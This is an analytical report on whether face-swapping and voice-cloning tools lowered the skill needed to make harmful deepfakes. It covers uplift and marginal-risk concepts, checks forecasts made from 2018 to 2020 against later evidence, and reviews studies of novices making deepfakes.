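# Did AI remove the skill barrier to harmful synthetic media? Checking the predictions about face-swapping and voice cloning

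## What a skill barrier is and how removing one can lead to harm

Synthetic media are images, audio and video that machine learning has generated or altered. Deepfakes are synthetic media that show a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. Face-swapping replaces one person's face with another's in an image or video, so that footage of an actor seems to show a politician. Voice cloning uses a recording of a person to produce speech that sounds like them, saying whatever words the user supplies.

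From 2017 on, researchers and officials predicted that face-swapping and voice-cloning tools would let people with no training make convincing fakes, and that serious harm would follow. The first prediction could be right even if the second is wrong, because a tool can make a task easy for everyone and still change little if something other than skill was holding people back.

People now claim that AI gives the unskilled expert abilities in biological weapons and computer attacks as well as deepfakes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes many tools for making fakes as cheap or free and usable without technical expertise. It also describes packaged AI tools on underground markets that lower the skill needed for computer attacks, and AI developers who added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would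 help novices make biological weapons. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an international expert consensus that AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, judged that its Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, though it could not replace rare expert talent. Of these fields, synthetic media has the longest record of amateurs using AI tools.

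### Skill, uplift and marginal risk

A skill barrier is the knowledge and practice a person needs before they can complete a task. Written instructions mostly cannot replace practice, because much of what it teaches is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing or from one another and find hard to write down. Michael Polanyi, the physical chemist and philosopher who introduced the idea, summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". In a classic study, *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser and found nobody who had managed it from written sources alone. One reason, Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), was that the lead from a heavy capacitor had to be short, which a circuit diagram did not show. People working from the diagram stood the capacitor on the bench, which left the lead too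 long, and their lasers did not work.

The 1974 paper also describes a way around the barrier. After failing to build a laser, one British laboratory bought a finished one from a manufacturer. The buyers no longer needed the missing know-how, because the manufacturer now handled details such as the length of the lead, though as physicists they presumably already knew how to use a laser. Software can do the same on a much larger scale, because a finished program costs almost nothing to copy. A novice, meaning a person with no direct experience of the task, whatever their other training, may therefore be able to do a task that involves a lot of tacit knowledge. This depends on whether somebody can build the know-how into a product, and on how much of the task the product covers.

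In this report, uplift is how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the same person's chance without it. The word has no settled use elsewhere, so two people who agree that a model "provides uplift" may mean different things. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute applies it to harmful tasks and bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over an earlier one.

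Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring uplift as performance with the AI divided by performance without it. A ratio of 5 means that people do five times as well with the AI. The unaided group keeps its search engines and ordinary software, because taking those away would exaggerate the AI's effect. If unaided people cannot do the task at all, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that deserves the highest level of scrutiny. However, a small trial cannot establish that unaided people never succeed, since twenty of them could all fail even if the true success rate were one in ten.

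What the experimenter counts as performance also matters. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) distinguish knowledge-based uplift, which shows in the plans people can write, from "real uplift", which shows in the physical work they can carry out. The same distinction applies to fakes, because someone who has read a clear explanation of face-swapping still has to make the video.

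Marginal risk is the harm a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it. For deceptive media, the existing means include cheapfakes, which are misleading material made without AI, such as a slowed-down video or a photograph with a false caption. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists what an assessment of marginal risk has to cover: the threat, how much of it already exists, the current defences, any evidence that the technology adds to the threat, how easily the defences could adapt, and the assumptions behind the assessment. The paper checks seven published analyses of misuse against this list and finds six incomplete.

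Kapoor and colleagues also applied the method to AI models that anyone can download. They judged the marginal risk considerable for non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of a person made or shared without their consent. Photoshop had made altered images of this kind possible long before, but once somebody has adapted a model to produce them, non-experts find it much easier to use than Photoshop. For automated searches for flaws in software, they judged the marginal risk low in February 2024. That judgment soon became outdated. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues described AI systems as particularly good at finding such flaws.

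### From a capability to sustained misuse

*Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) describes how a laboratory demonstration, which harms nobody directly, can lead to harm, using voice cloning as its running example.

First, people with bad intentions have to know that the capability exists and believe that it will help them. People who already do something similar, such as sharing misleadingly edited recordings, are more likely to notice it. In an organised group, whoever notices it may also have to persuade a superior that the new method is worth the cost.

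The skill barrier belongs to the next stage, deployment. Ovadya and Whittlestone argue that it depends on several factors, not simply on whether someone has machine-learning expertise. One is talent, meaning whether the job needs a machine-learning specialist, a programmer, or just someone who can run a program. Another is reproducibility, or how easily an outsider can recreate the capability from the papers, code and models that its inventors have released. If a product has built-in restrictions, such as a check that the owner of the voice consents, it matters how hard they are to get round. A capability also spreads faster if it fits an existing criminal routine (they call this "slottability"). A gang that already runs telephone scams, for example, can add a cloned voice without changing anything else about its business. Outside conditions matter too. In 2019 it was easy in the United States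 to make a call appear to come from a relative's number, which made a cloned voice more useful.

Ovadya and Whittlestone's best example of a falling barrier is the generation of fake photographs of faces, rather than face-swapping or voice cloning. For well over a year, people with the right expertise had been able to generate fairly good photographs of people who don't exist. Then websites appeared that instantly produced such a face for any visitor. People creating fake accounts could easily use these faces instead of stolen photographs, which a reverse image search can expose. Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expressions in a video as it plays, was the opposite case. Three years after its invention, nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product, so Ovadya and Whittlestone thought harmful use was much less likely.

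The last stage is sustained use, which depends on return. Criminals are likely to drop a method that earns too little or gets them caught. They may also drop a method that works if they can't tell that it does. This part of the account fits fraud better than abuse, because a person who makes a sexual image of a classmate is not running a business and may do serious harm by using a tool once.

Ovadya and Whittlestone call movement along the path an "access ratchet", because society generally cannot take access back once people have it. A capability that is easy to use and has proved profitable is much harder to deal with than one still in the laboratory. So a lack of misuse so far is weak evidence that a technique is safe. A technique that nobody has misused yet may need years of engineering before most people can use it, or it may need only a convenient website.

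When software does all the work, people with minimal technical ability can cause harm, like the "script kiddies" who break into computers with programs they could not have written. So can people with weak motives, who will spend five minutes on a joke or a grudge but would never have spent a month learning the craft.

### Multiplying the steps

A short formula shows how much difference the removal of a barrier can make:

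expected harm = number of attempts × probability that every necessary step succeeds × harm per success

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare the danger thresholds that AI companies set for themselves. The middle term, an attempt's chance of success, is itself a product. If an attempt needs three steps, its chance of success is the chance that the first works, times the chance that the second works given that the first has, times the chance that the third works given that both have.

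One hypothetical example is a fraud that depends on a fake recording. The figures are made up, only to show the arithmetic.

| Step | Chance without the tool | Chance with the tool | Most that improving this step alone could multiply success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Making the fake | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Reaching the victim | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| The victim acting on it | 0.02 | 0.02 | 50 |
| All three | 0.001 | 0.009 | |

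Improving one step raises the number of successes in 10,000 attempts from 10 to 90, a ninefold increase, but more than 99 in 100 attempts still fail. Reporting only one of these facts is misleading.

The last column comes from a short calculation. Let p be the chance of getting past the skill barrier and r the chance that everything else then goes right. Without the tool, the chance of success is p × r. A perfect tool raises p to 1, which makes the chance of success r. Removing the barrier can therefore multiply the chance of success by at most r / (p × r), or 1/p. For the beginner in the table, the limit is ten. For a skilled forger who already succeeds 95 times in 100, it is about 1.05, which is almost no gain. The limit applies to experiments too. In the laboratory pilot that Romero-Severson and colleagues ran, three of the five participants without AI finished the task within two attempts,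 so even a perfect tool could have raised the success rate by at most two thirds.

"Making the fake" here means making one that is good enough to cause the harm, and this quality threshold varies with the harm. A fake voice asking a frightened parent for money over a bad phone line can be less convincing than a video that journalists will examine frame by frame. Some harms also need fewer steps. A sexual image can humiliate its subject even when everyone who sees it knows it is fake, so nobody has to be deceived. If the third row is removed from the table, the same tool raises the chance of success from 0.05 to 0.45. That is still a ninefold increase, but it adds 4,000 successes per 10,000 attempts, compared with 80 for the fraud.

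The gain is smaller if the fraudster has another way to get a fake. Suppose that a fraudster who can't make one has a 0.4 chance of finding someone who will do it for a fee. The step then fails only if both routes fail. If the two chances are independent, the step succeeds with probability 1 − (0.9 × 0.6), or 0.46, before the tool arrives, and 1 − (0.1 × 0.6), or 0.94, afterwards. The tool now slightly more than doubles the chance of success, instead of multiplying it by nine. This increase over the baseline is the marginal risk, so the baseline must be estimated as carefully as the tool's effect. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses an estimate of risk with little or no AI as the reference point for any estimate of uplift.

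The limit of 1/p applies only to each attempt, so total harm can grow further if people make more attempts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) therefore distinguishes a higher chance of success ("efficacy uplift") from a larger number of attacks ("volume uplift") and from the ability to attack richer and better defended victims ("target uplift"). A skilled forger whose success rate barely improves may still make many more attempts if a week's work now takes a minute. People who never tried because they knew they would fail may also start trying.

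Anyone who taught themselves to make convincing fakes in the early days was probably patient and resourceful, and may also have been good at finding victims and talking to them. People who arrive once the skill is unnecessary don't need that patience or resourcefulness to make a fake, so their r may well be lower. If it is, a forecaster who multiplies the large number of newcomers by the early experts' r will predict too much harm. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their own model does not vary the chances of each step with the type of attacker, and that it neglects correlation between steps.

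## What was predicted, and how to state it so that it can be checked

Most well-known forecasts about deepfakes date from 2018 to 2020. Almost all the forecasters expected the tools to become easy to use, but they disagreed about who would bother to use them and how much damage would follow. Few said what would prove them wrong.

### The alarmed forecasts

In February 2018, twenty-six researchers from universities, companies and other organisations published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018). They argued that AI would lower the cost of attacks, so that more people could carry them out, more often and against more targets. They reasoned that a trained system can do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, that extra copies need only computing power, and that outsiders often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks.

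Brundage and colleagues gave fake recordings as one example. Most people can't imitate someone else's voice, but software was learning to, and the researchers saw no obvious reason why its output could not become indistinguishable from a genuine recording. They also imagined realistic videos of state leaders making inflammatory remarks.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", published in February 2018, covers only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, which gives its forecast a deadline of February 2023. But it presents its scenarios as illustrations, some of which might never happen even if the technology allowed them, and it predicts a worse threat only if nobody develops adequate defences. These conditions are sensible for a warning, but they make the forecast hard to check, because if the harm never comes, either the forecast was wrong or somebody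 built the defences.

The boldest claim about skill came from the law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) in *Deep Fakes*, an article first circulated in 2018. They wrote that the technology would reach "both sophisticated and unsophisticated actors", whatever anyone did to prevent it. A dangerous technology spreads slowly if it needs something scarce that governments can guard, such as plutonium. Deepfakes mainly need knowledge, which the academics and companies who have it often want to publish or sell. Chesney and Citron expected user-friendly tools to follow, as they had for image editing and malware. They also predicted a "liar's dividend", meaning that once people know recordings can be fake, a guilty person can dismiss a real one.

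Politicians and security firms were more specific about dates. Meneses (2021), in *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections*, collected about a dozen warnings, many about the November 2020 presidential election. Adam Schiff, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, told social media companies to act before "viral deepfakes have polluted the 2020 elections". Matt Price of the security firm ZeroFox asked what would happen if a deepfake went viral two or three days before a vote. In one survey, 42% of respondents thought it very or extremely likely that someone would use deepfakes to mislead voters that year. Chesney and Citron had written that well-timed fakes were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later", but no election result can refute that prediction because it sets no deadline.

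The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, was more measured. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2020) described the underlying technology as widely available at low cost. It warned that deepfakes could influence elections, but noted that people had so far used them mainly for non-consensual pornography.

### A bet on the 2018 midterms

In June 2018 a group of researchers bet on whether, by the end of that year, a political deepfake would pass 2 million views before anyone debunked it. The group included Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar who had worked on the Brundage report, and Tim Hwang, who directed an AI ethics initiative run by Harvard and MIT. The stakes were Manhattan cocktails for the "yes" camp and tiki drinks for the "no" camp, according to *Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal* (2018).

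The "no" camp appears to have won. Hwang wrote in Undark's *How worried should we be about deepfakes* (13 December 2018) that the technology had not appeared in the midterm elections. A few months later, The Verge's *Deepfake propaganda is not a real problem* reported that Twitter and Facebook had exposed tens of thousands of fake accounts without finding any deepfake videos among their posts. The closest example in the article was an anti-Trump video in Belgium, which a political group had openly sponsored and made with ordinary editing software.

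The bet was unusually well stated. It had a deadline, a measure of reach, and a condition ("before anyone debunked it") that ruled out demonstrations such as the BuzzFeed video in which the comedian Jordan Peele impersonated Barack Obama. It could still have been hard to settle. In 2025 a deepfake of the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, apparently announcing new transport rules, drew over two million views, according to DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025). The news agency AFP debunked it, but the final total doesn't show how many people had watched it by the time AFP published, which one would need to know to settle a bet on that video.

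Hwang also bet that deepfakes would play no significant part in the 2020 elections. A year before the vote, the security firm Nisos said it did not expect deepfakes to be widely used in disinformation campaigns in the near term, including in that election. Meneses judges Nisos right, but argues that the warnings themselves helped prevent malicious deepfakes by prompting new platform rules, new laws and greater public caution. If so, the forecasters who raised the alarm deserve some credit for the outcome. The best evidence for this would be examples of defences working, such as platforms catching attempted fakes, but Meneses offers few. Twitter reported that it had labelled 300,000 tweets around the election as misleading, but did not mention deepfakes.

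The Verge offered a simpler explanation, that propagandists had the technology but did not find it useful, because edited clips and plain lies already worked. The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven’t Destroyed Democracy—Yet* (2024) later pointed out that intelligence agencies had long been able to pay for retouched photographs and voice impersonators. If that is right, a lack of skill never held governments back, though it may still have held back everyone else.

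### The best sceptical forecast

Hwang set out the sceptical case in two papers in 2020. In the first, *Deepfakes*, written for NATO's centre on strategic communications, Hwang agreed with the alarmed forecasters that the tools would become commodities. Building a state-of-the-art generator took expertise, a lot of data and several processors costing thousands of dollars each. But the finished model is a small piece of software that someone else can put into an app, so a few skilled people can supply everyone. Volkert and Ajder, in *Analyzing the Commoditization of Deepfakes*, expected part of this supply to be a paid service, with websites and marketplace sellers running open-source tools for their customers.

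Hwang thought that detection would limit the threat from these common fakes. Many detectors are machine-learning systems that learn from examples. A popular app fills the web with examples, so detectors should be best at catching the fakes that are easiest to make. Fakes from an unfamiliar model are much more likely to evade detection. Hwang considered well-resourced groups the greater threat, because they could build their own model, release nothing that might help train a detector, and hold a fake back until a crucial moment.

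Hwang expected scarce data to limit who could be a victim. Researchers had mostly faked celebrities and politicians because plenty of footage of them existed, and fakes of people with less footage would be worse. People making fakes would also still have to write a believable script and choose a plausible setting, because the models were "puppets" that could not take context into account.

In a second paper, for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hwang reached the same conclusions about common and tailored fakes. Hwang added that even capable groups would hesitate, because a custom model takes time to train, the right data may be hard to get, and the group has to avoid being identified. One proposal was to mark public datasets so that any model trained on them would produce easily recognisable fakes. Skilled attackers would then have to gather their own data.

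Keir Giles, a specialist on Russia, was sceptical because of public awareness rather than detection. He argued that people had heard so much about deepfakes that nobody would fall for one. Lawfare's *All's Clear for Deepfakes* cites Giles and Hwang as examples of a complacency it then disputes.

Hwang's forecast is the most useful of the sceptical ones because it includes reasons that can each be checked separately. But it covers only disinformation, which has to spread in public, where platforms can look for it. A detector on a social network does not protect an accountant who gets a phone call from a cloned voice, or a teenager whose classmates share a sexual image in a private chat.

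Bateman (2020) made this distinction explicit in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System*. "Broadcast" fakes are released to the public, while "narrowcast" fakes are sent directly to a victim by phone, text message or email, which are relatively unmonitored. He also doubted the limit on data. Only two months after Hwang's first paper, he described techniques that could produce a moving deepfake from a single photograph.

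In July 2020, Bateman, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, judged the financial threat low. The experts he consulted disagreed sharply about whether it would stay low, and there were too few cases to settle the matter. He therefore compared each of ten scenarios with a scheme that criminals already ran. For imposter scams, for example, he started from the $667 million that US residents had reported losing in 2019.

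Some of the resulting predictions were specific. Voice cloning would suit scammers who research a victim's family or employer, but would be "neither feasible nor profitable" for those who ring thousands of pensioners and pretend to be a grandchild. Online extortionists were unlikely to shift to deepfakes on a large scale, because bluffing already made money and took little skill. Bateman expected some victims to suffer serious losses, but thought total losses would almost certainly remain too small to affect a whole economy.

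### The 90% forecast

The best-known number in this debate comes from a 2022 report by Europol, the EU's police agency. Maggie Harrison's article about it was headlined "Experts: 90% of Online Content Will Be AI-Generated by 2026". The report itself, as Harrison quotes it, made a weaker claim, citing unnamed experts for the view that "as much as 90 percent of online content may be synthetically generated" by that year. Read literally, this is compatible with any share from zero to 90%, because "as much as" makes 90% a ceiling and "may" makes even that only a possibility.

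Europol added that most synthetic media serves purposes such as gaming or improving services, so its prediction was not a forecast of harm. The percentage would also depend on whether "online content" means web pages, files or hours of viewing. A 2026 article from the University of Technology Sydney lists the Europol report in its references alongside the company Graphite's counts of AI-written online articles, but even a perfect count of articles could not settle a claim about all kinds of content.

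### How good a fake has to be

Chesney and Citron's claim about "unsophisticated actors" is hard to check without specifying how realistic a fake those actors have to produce. Chesney and Citron describe a New York Times reporter who fed nearly 3,000 photographs into FakeApp, an early face-swapping program, and got a semi-realistic video of his own face on an actor's body. For a realistic video, he needed help from someone with experience. So the program had removed the skill barrier to semi-realistic fakes but not to realistic ones.

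Humiliation has the lowest quality threshold, since viewers need only recognise the victim.

A fake may not have to be very good to fool someone in a hurry. Bateman expected many victims to blame flaws in a cloned voice on a bad phone connection, or to miss them under pressure. According to ETCentric's *Quality of Deepfakes and Textfakes Increase Potential Impact*, Hwang said that fakes on social media "don't have to be perfect" because people take in information so quickly. Chesney and Citron describe a 2018 case in which someone altered a photograph of Emma González, a survivor of the Parkland school shooting, to make her appear to be tearing up the US Constitution. The fake was poor and the original was easy to find, but many people believed the fake.

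Surviving forensic scrutiny is the hardest standard to meet, and its difficulty depends on who examines the fake. The winning program in Facebook's detection contest missed more than a third of the test fakes, as Meneses notes, so getting past an automated filter proves little. A laboratory with the original file is a tougher test. Even a technically flawless fake can fail, because investigators also ask where it came from and whether other evidence supports it.

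Some deceptions don't require fake footage. In June 2018, eight people died in riots in India after a video that seemed to show a child being kidnapped circulated on WhatsApp. According to CSIS's *Trust Your Eyes?*, the footage came from a Pakistani child safety campaign.

### Twelve claims

A claim can be checked if it specifies who will do what, how well and by when, and what measurement would settle it. The table restates the forecasts in that form. The February 2023 deadline comes from Brundage and colleagues, and the November 2020 deadline comes from warnings about that year's election. Most of the other forecasters gave no date, so the table uses the end of 2025 for their forecasts.

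| No. | Claim | Forecaster | What would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | By February 2023, a novice can make a face-swapped sexual image in which acquaintances recognise the victim. | Brundage and colleagues; Chesney and Citron | The skill, time and equipment that the available tools required |
| 2 | By February 2023, a novice can clone a private person's voice well enough to fool a hurried relative or colleague on the phone. | Brundage and colleagues | The same, plus listening tests |
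| 3 | By the end of 2025, a novice can make a video of a public figure that survives forensic scrutiny. | Chesney and Citron, on a strong reading | How often experts misjudge novices' fakes |
| 4 | By the end of 2025, people without technical training make most synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery. | Chesney and Citron, by implication | Surveys and case records |
| 5 | By the US election of November 2020, a malicious political deepfake passes 2 million views before anyone debunks it. | Schiff and others feared it; Nisos and Hwang expected no significant use | View counts at the time of debunking |
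| 6 | By the end of 2025, a deepfake changes the result of a national election. | Chesney and Citron | Votes moved, compared with the winning margin |
| 7 | Up to the end of 2025, detection stops most fakes made with common tools before they spread widely. | Hwang | The share of such fakes that platforms remove, and how fast |
| 8 | Up to the end of 2025, the most damaging political deepfakes come from well-resourced groups with custom models. | Hwang | The origin of the worst documented cases |
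| 9 | Up to the end of 2025, people with little public footage or audio remain hard to fake. | Hwang | The least material needed to reach each quality threshold |
| 10 | Up to the end of 2025, cloned voices remain rare in scams that call victims at random. | Bateman | The share of investigated scams with a confirmed clone |
| 11 | Up to the end of 2025, losses from synthetic media stay too small to affect a healthy national economy. | Bateman | Confirmed losses, compared with all fraud and with national income |
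| 12 | By 2026, 90% of online content is synthetic. | Headlines citing Europol | A random sample of a stated kind of content |

A forecaster can be right about one claim and wrong about another. For instance, if claim 1 is true and claim 6 is false, Chesney and Citron had a better understanding of how the tools would spread than of elections.

### Why counts mislead

Several of these claims depend on counting deepfakes, and many of the counts come from companies that sell detection. In 2019 one of them, Deeptrace, reported 14,678 deepfake videos online, almost twice as many as seven months earlier. Even an honest count can rise when nobody makes new videos, because a company that improves its search will find more of the existing ones.

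Automated counts can also be badly wrong when the thing counted is rare. Suppose that 1,000 of 10 million videos are deepfakes, and that a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of genuine videos. It will flag 900 deepfakes and 99,990 genuine videos. Counting every flagged video as a deepfake would give a total about a hundred times too high.

Definitions of "deepfake" also vary. Bateman (July 2020) limited the term to video and audio, while Hwang (May 2020) also included still images and Meneses (January 2021) included text. All three definitions are reasonable, but counts based on them cannot be compared.

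The British government's estimate that people shared 8 million deepfakes in 2025, up from 500,000 in 2023, has several of these problems. The 2023 figure appears to come from an estimate that DeepMedia, another detection company, gave Reuters that spring. That estimate covered video and voice deepfakes on social media worldwide, not just in Britain, and it was partly a forecast because more than half the year remained. The 8 million figure was also circulating as a prediction before 2025 ended.

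The arithmetic suggests how someone could have arrived at it. Eight million is exactly 16 times 500,000, which is what four doublings in two years would produce. If deepfakes double every d months, the total after two years is

500,000 × 2^(24/d)

With d = 6, the result is 8 million. With d = 7, roughly the rate Deeptrace reported in 2019, it is about 5.4 million, and with d = 12 it is 2 million. Increasing the assumed doubling time from 6 months to 7 therefore reduces the total by about a third.

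Even an accurate total of 8 million would leave out most of the information needed to check the claims in the table. It would not show how many of the deepfakes were malicious and how many were jokes or film effects. "Shared" might mean 8 million different recordings or a much smaller number that people passed on many times. Working out how likely a user was to come across a deepfake would also require the number of all videos and recordings shared that year. Plotting the figures for 2019, 2023 and 2025 as a single curve would be a mistake, because Deeptrace counted videos that were online at a particular time, while DeepMedia estimated a year's sharing and included audio. Part of the apparent growth comes from this change in what was counted.

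## How much skill face-swapping has demanded since 2017

Counts don't show whether a novice can make a recognisable face-swap, or a video that survives forensic scrutiny. That depends on how much work the tools leave to the user, which was a great deal in 2017 but very little by 2026, at least for a short clip that nobody examines closely.

### How the 2017 method works

The method that spread in 2017 uses two kinds of neural network. An encoder turns a picture of a face into a short list of numbers, and a decoder turns the numbers back into a picture. To swap two people's faces, the user trains one encoder on both of them but gives each person a separate decoder. Training adjusts all three networks to reduce the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the original pictures and the rebuilt ones:

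error = |x_A − D_A(E(x_A))| + |x_B − D_B(E(x_B))|

Here x_A is a picture of person A, E is the shared encoder, and D_A is A's decoder. The second half is the same for person B.

The list of numbers is too short to hold a whole picture. Because the same encoder handles pictures of both people, the numbers tend to record what varies from one picture to the next, such as expression, head angle and lighting. Each decoder supplies the features of one person's face, which stay the same.

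After training, the user swaps the decoders. A frame showing A goes through the shared encoder and then through B's decoder, giving D_B(E(x_A)), which is B's face with A's expression. The program does this for every frame and pastes the results into the footage. *The limited future of deepfakes* points out that the system is a plain encoder and decoder, and that training sometimes takes weeks. Popular accounts often mistakenly call the system a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes fakes and a second tries to spot them.

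The formula also shows why the method took skill. It measures how well each decoder rebuilds its own person's face, but not how good the swap is, because there is no real picture of B with A's exact expression to compare the swap with. Users had to judge the swap by eye and, if it wasn't good enough, decide whether to train the model longer or find better pictures.

### Collecting, training and repairing

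In 2018 the journalism institute Poynter tried to make a deepfake with a consumer tool and "failed miserably" (Poynter, 2019). In June 2019, believable fakes still took several days of work.

Timothy B. Lee, a technology reporter at Ars Technica, got further in December 2019. According to the Daily Dot, Lee spent two weeks and $552 putting the face of Data, the android in Star Trek, onto footage of Mark Zuckerberg in Congress. Lee cut hours of video to nine minutes of one face and seven of the other. Training took almost a week on a rented machine with four powerful graphics cards, according to Lee's account, carried by MacSurfer. The finished video was 38 seconds long and not very convincing.

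Private people were harder to fake than celebrities. The Glass Room, a public education project about technology, tried the method with a team member's Facebook photographs. People choose which pictures to post, so the collection lacked many of the expressions a video needs, and the face looked wrong from the side.

Professionals also underestimated how much work a deepfake takes. *Why We Made This Deepfake*, by Panetta and Burgund, describes a video in which Richard Nixon mourns two astronauts lost on the Moon. They had expected the video to be easy to make, but they needed two AI systems and an actor.

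The best-known fakes made this way are the Tom Cruise videos that appeared on TikTok in early 2021. Their maker, the Belgian visual effects artist Chris Ume, described the process to Kahn (2021) in *Deepfake master behind those viral Tom Cruise videos*. Ume trained free, open-source software on 13,000 pictures of Cruise and then on another 5,000 to 6,000, which took about two months. Each short clip then took two or three days to generate and another 24 hours to repair by hand. Ume checked every frame for eyes that pointed the wrong way or hair that changed between frames. Helmus (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Deepfakes, and Disinformation*, adds that the work needed two graphics processors costing at least $5,795 each.

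The videos also needed Miles Fisher, an impersonator who already looked like Cruise and could copy his voice and mannerisms. In some moments viewers saw Fisher's own face rather than a computer-generated one. The videos fooled some detection software, and Hany Farid, an expert in video forensics, thought the mouth was the actor's real one. Analysts who examined the clips by hand still found signs of forgery.

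Anyone could have downloaded the same software, but Ume told Kahn that "normal consumers cannot do what I did," and the record up to 2021 supports him. A patient amateur could use the software to make crude swaps, while convincing ones required an artist. In July 2022, Helmus still considered high-quality video beyond what amateurs could make.

### Training once, on many people

By 2019, researchers had already published face-swapping software that avoided most of this work because it needed no training on either person in the swap, as *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?* (Mehta, Jagatap and colleagues, 2023) notes in its survey of the field.

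One common way to build such a model starts with videos of a large number of people. The training program takes two frames from the same video. The model receives the first frame in full, but only the pose and expression from the second, and has to rebuild the second frame:

error = |x_2 − G(x_1, m(x_2))|

Here m extracts the pose and expression, and G draws the new picture. That picture can be compared with the real second frame, so this time the error measures whether the model can give a person a new expression. After training on enough people, the model can do this with a face that was never in its training data. The user supplies a photograph of one person and a video of another, and the model makes the face in the photograph move like the one in the video.

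The developers now collect the pictures, judge when the training is good enough and correct the typical faults once for all later users. Lee and Ume did this work for each new face. The British laboratory in Collins's study bought a similar shortcut when it gave up building its own laser.

At first, animation models of this type produced low-quality video. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) used one that needs only a single portrait and a close-up video of someone else's face. The model's output measures 256 by 256 pixels, about a fourteenth as many as in an ordinary 1280 by 720 clip. For several years, then, people could make a poor-looking fake quickly, but a good-looking one took longer.

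### What novices managed in 2023

Mehta and colleagues knew of no earlier study of whether novices could make deepfakes. They recruited university students and asked them to produce a video of Kevin, a member of the research project, saying "Hello everyone, my name is Kevin and this is a Deepfake video". The students received three videos of Kevin, each about an hour long, and a six-second recording of someone else saying the sentence. They had two hours and could use any tool. To succeed, they had to use deepfake tools for both the picture and the voice, and combine the two.

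Nine of the 39 students made a complete fake, with both picture and voice. Six made only the picture, four made only the voice, and 20 made neither. The researchers then invited the same students back and gave them two programs with tutorials. Of the 29 who took part, 17 made a complete fake, again within two hours.

The percentages are rough because the groups are small. The 23% for the first part (9 of 39) has a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 38%, and the 59% for the second (17 of 29) has one of 41% to 74%. Both intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

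The increase is probably real, but the design can't show what caused it. Ten people dropped out between the two parts, and they may have been the least able or the least interested. Even if all ten would have failed, the second success rate would have been 17 of 39, or 44%, so the dropouts can't explain the whole rise. Practice might explain the rest, because everyone in the second part had already spent two hours on the same task with the same videos of Kevin. To separate the effect of the tools from that of practice, the study would have needed a second group that came back and again had to find its own tools.

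Students stuck for more than ten minutes could also ask a researcher for help, who would suggest a direction without fixing the code. In the first part, they made 28 such requests. Half were about debugging, mostly on a free cloud service for running code, and only four were about finding a tool. Mehta and colleagues still name finding the right tool as a main obstacle, alongside debugging, because success rose so much once they supplied the tools. A student who has chosen an unsuitable program may not know to ask about it, which could explain why so few requests were about tools. In the second part, ten of the 15 requests were still about debugging.

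These students were new to deepfakes, but even the least technical had taken an introductory computer science course or a class in visual effects, so a sample of the general public would probably have done worse. But other features of the study lower the estimate. Many students said they would have finished with more time, and some had slow connections or computers that could not run the software.

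No group attempted the task without AI, so the study measures what people could do with the tools but not how much the tools helped. A student who forged the video another way would have counted as a failure.

Making a complete fake was also much easier than making a good one. Five reviewers watched the results, and none of the fakes convinced them when picture and sound were combined. This isn't decisive, because the reviewers knew that the videos might be fake, and Kevin says in them that they are fake. The nine complete fakes from the first part are also too few to rule out a true success rate of up to 34%.

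With the sound off, the reviewers all found the videos from the second part realistic and free of distortion. They could tell the videos were fake because the voice sounded only vaguely like Kevin's and because, when they looked very carefully, the lips were slightly out of sync. So the picture was already good enough for a casual look, at least when the target had supplied three hours of footage facing the camera.

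Mehta and colleagues also report that detection software classified 80% of the deepfakes as fake, but that figure includes videos it marked only as suspicious. Of the 15 videos from the first part that had a fake picture, the software flagged eight (53.3%) as fake and four (26.7%) as suspicious, and it passed three. A platform that removed only the videos flagged as fake would have missed seven of the 15. In the video that passed most easily, a student had altered Kevin's lips with ordinary editing software, which makes it closer to a cheapfake than a deepfake.

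### The tools since 2023

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with later tools. The evidence on how much effort face-swapping has taken since then comes from people who tried the products and from researchers who recorded how they made their test material.

In Axios' *How to create your own personal deepfake* (September 2023), a reporter described ordering a video double. The customer sent a company a two-minute video and got back a likeness that would recite whatever they typed, which took "no specialized skill". WHYY's *It takes a few dollars and 8 minutes to create a deepfake* gives the cost and time in its headline. Two years later, setting up a double required less than two minutes of footage. In The Iowa Source's *It’s Easier Than Ever to Make Your Own Deepfakes with Sora 2*, the writer looked into a phone's camera, read three numbers aloud, and turned left and right. He could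 then put himself on a horse or on the Moon. Both were copying themselves with recordings made for the purpose, so their experience shows how easy the software was to use, but not how easily they could have faked somebody else.

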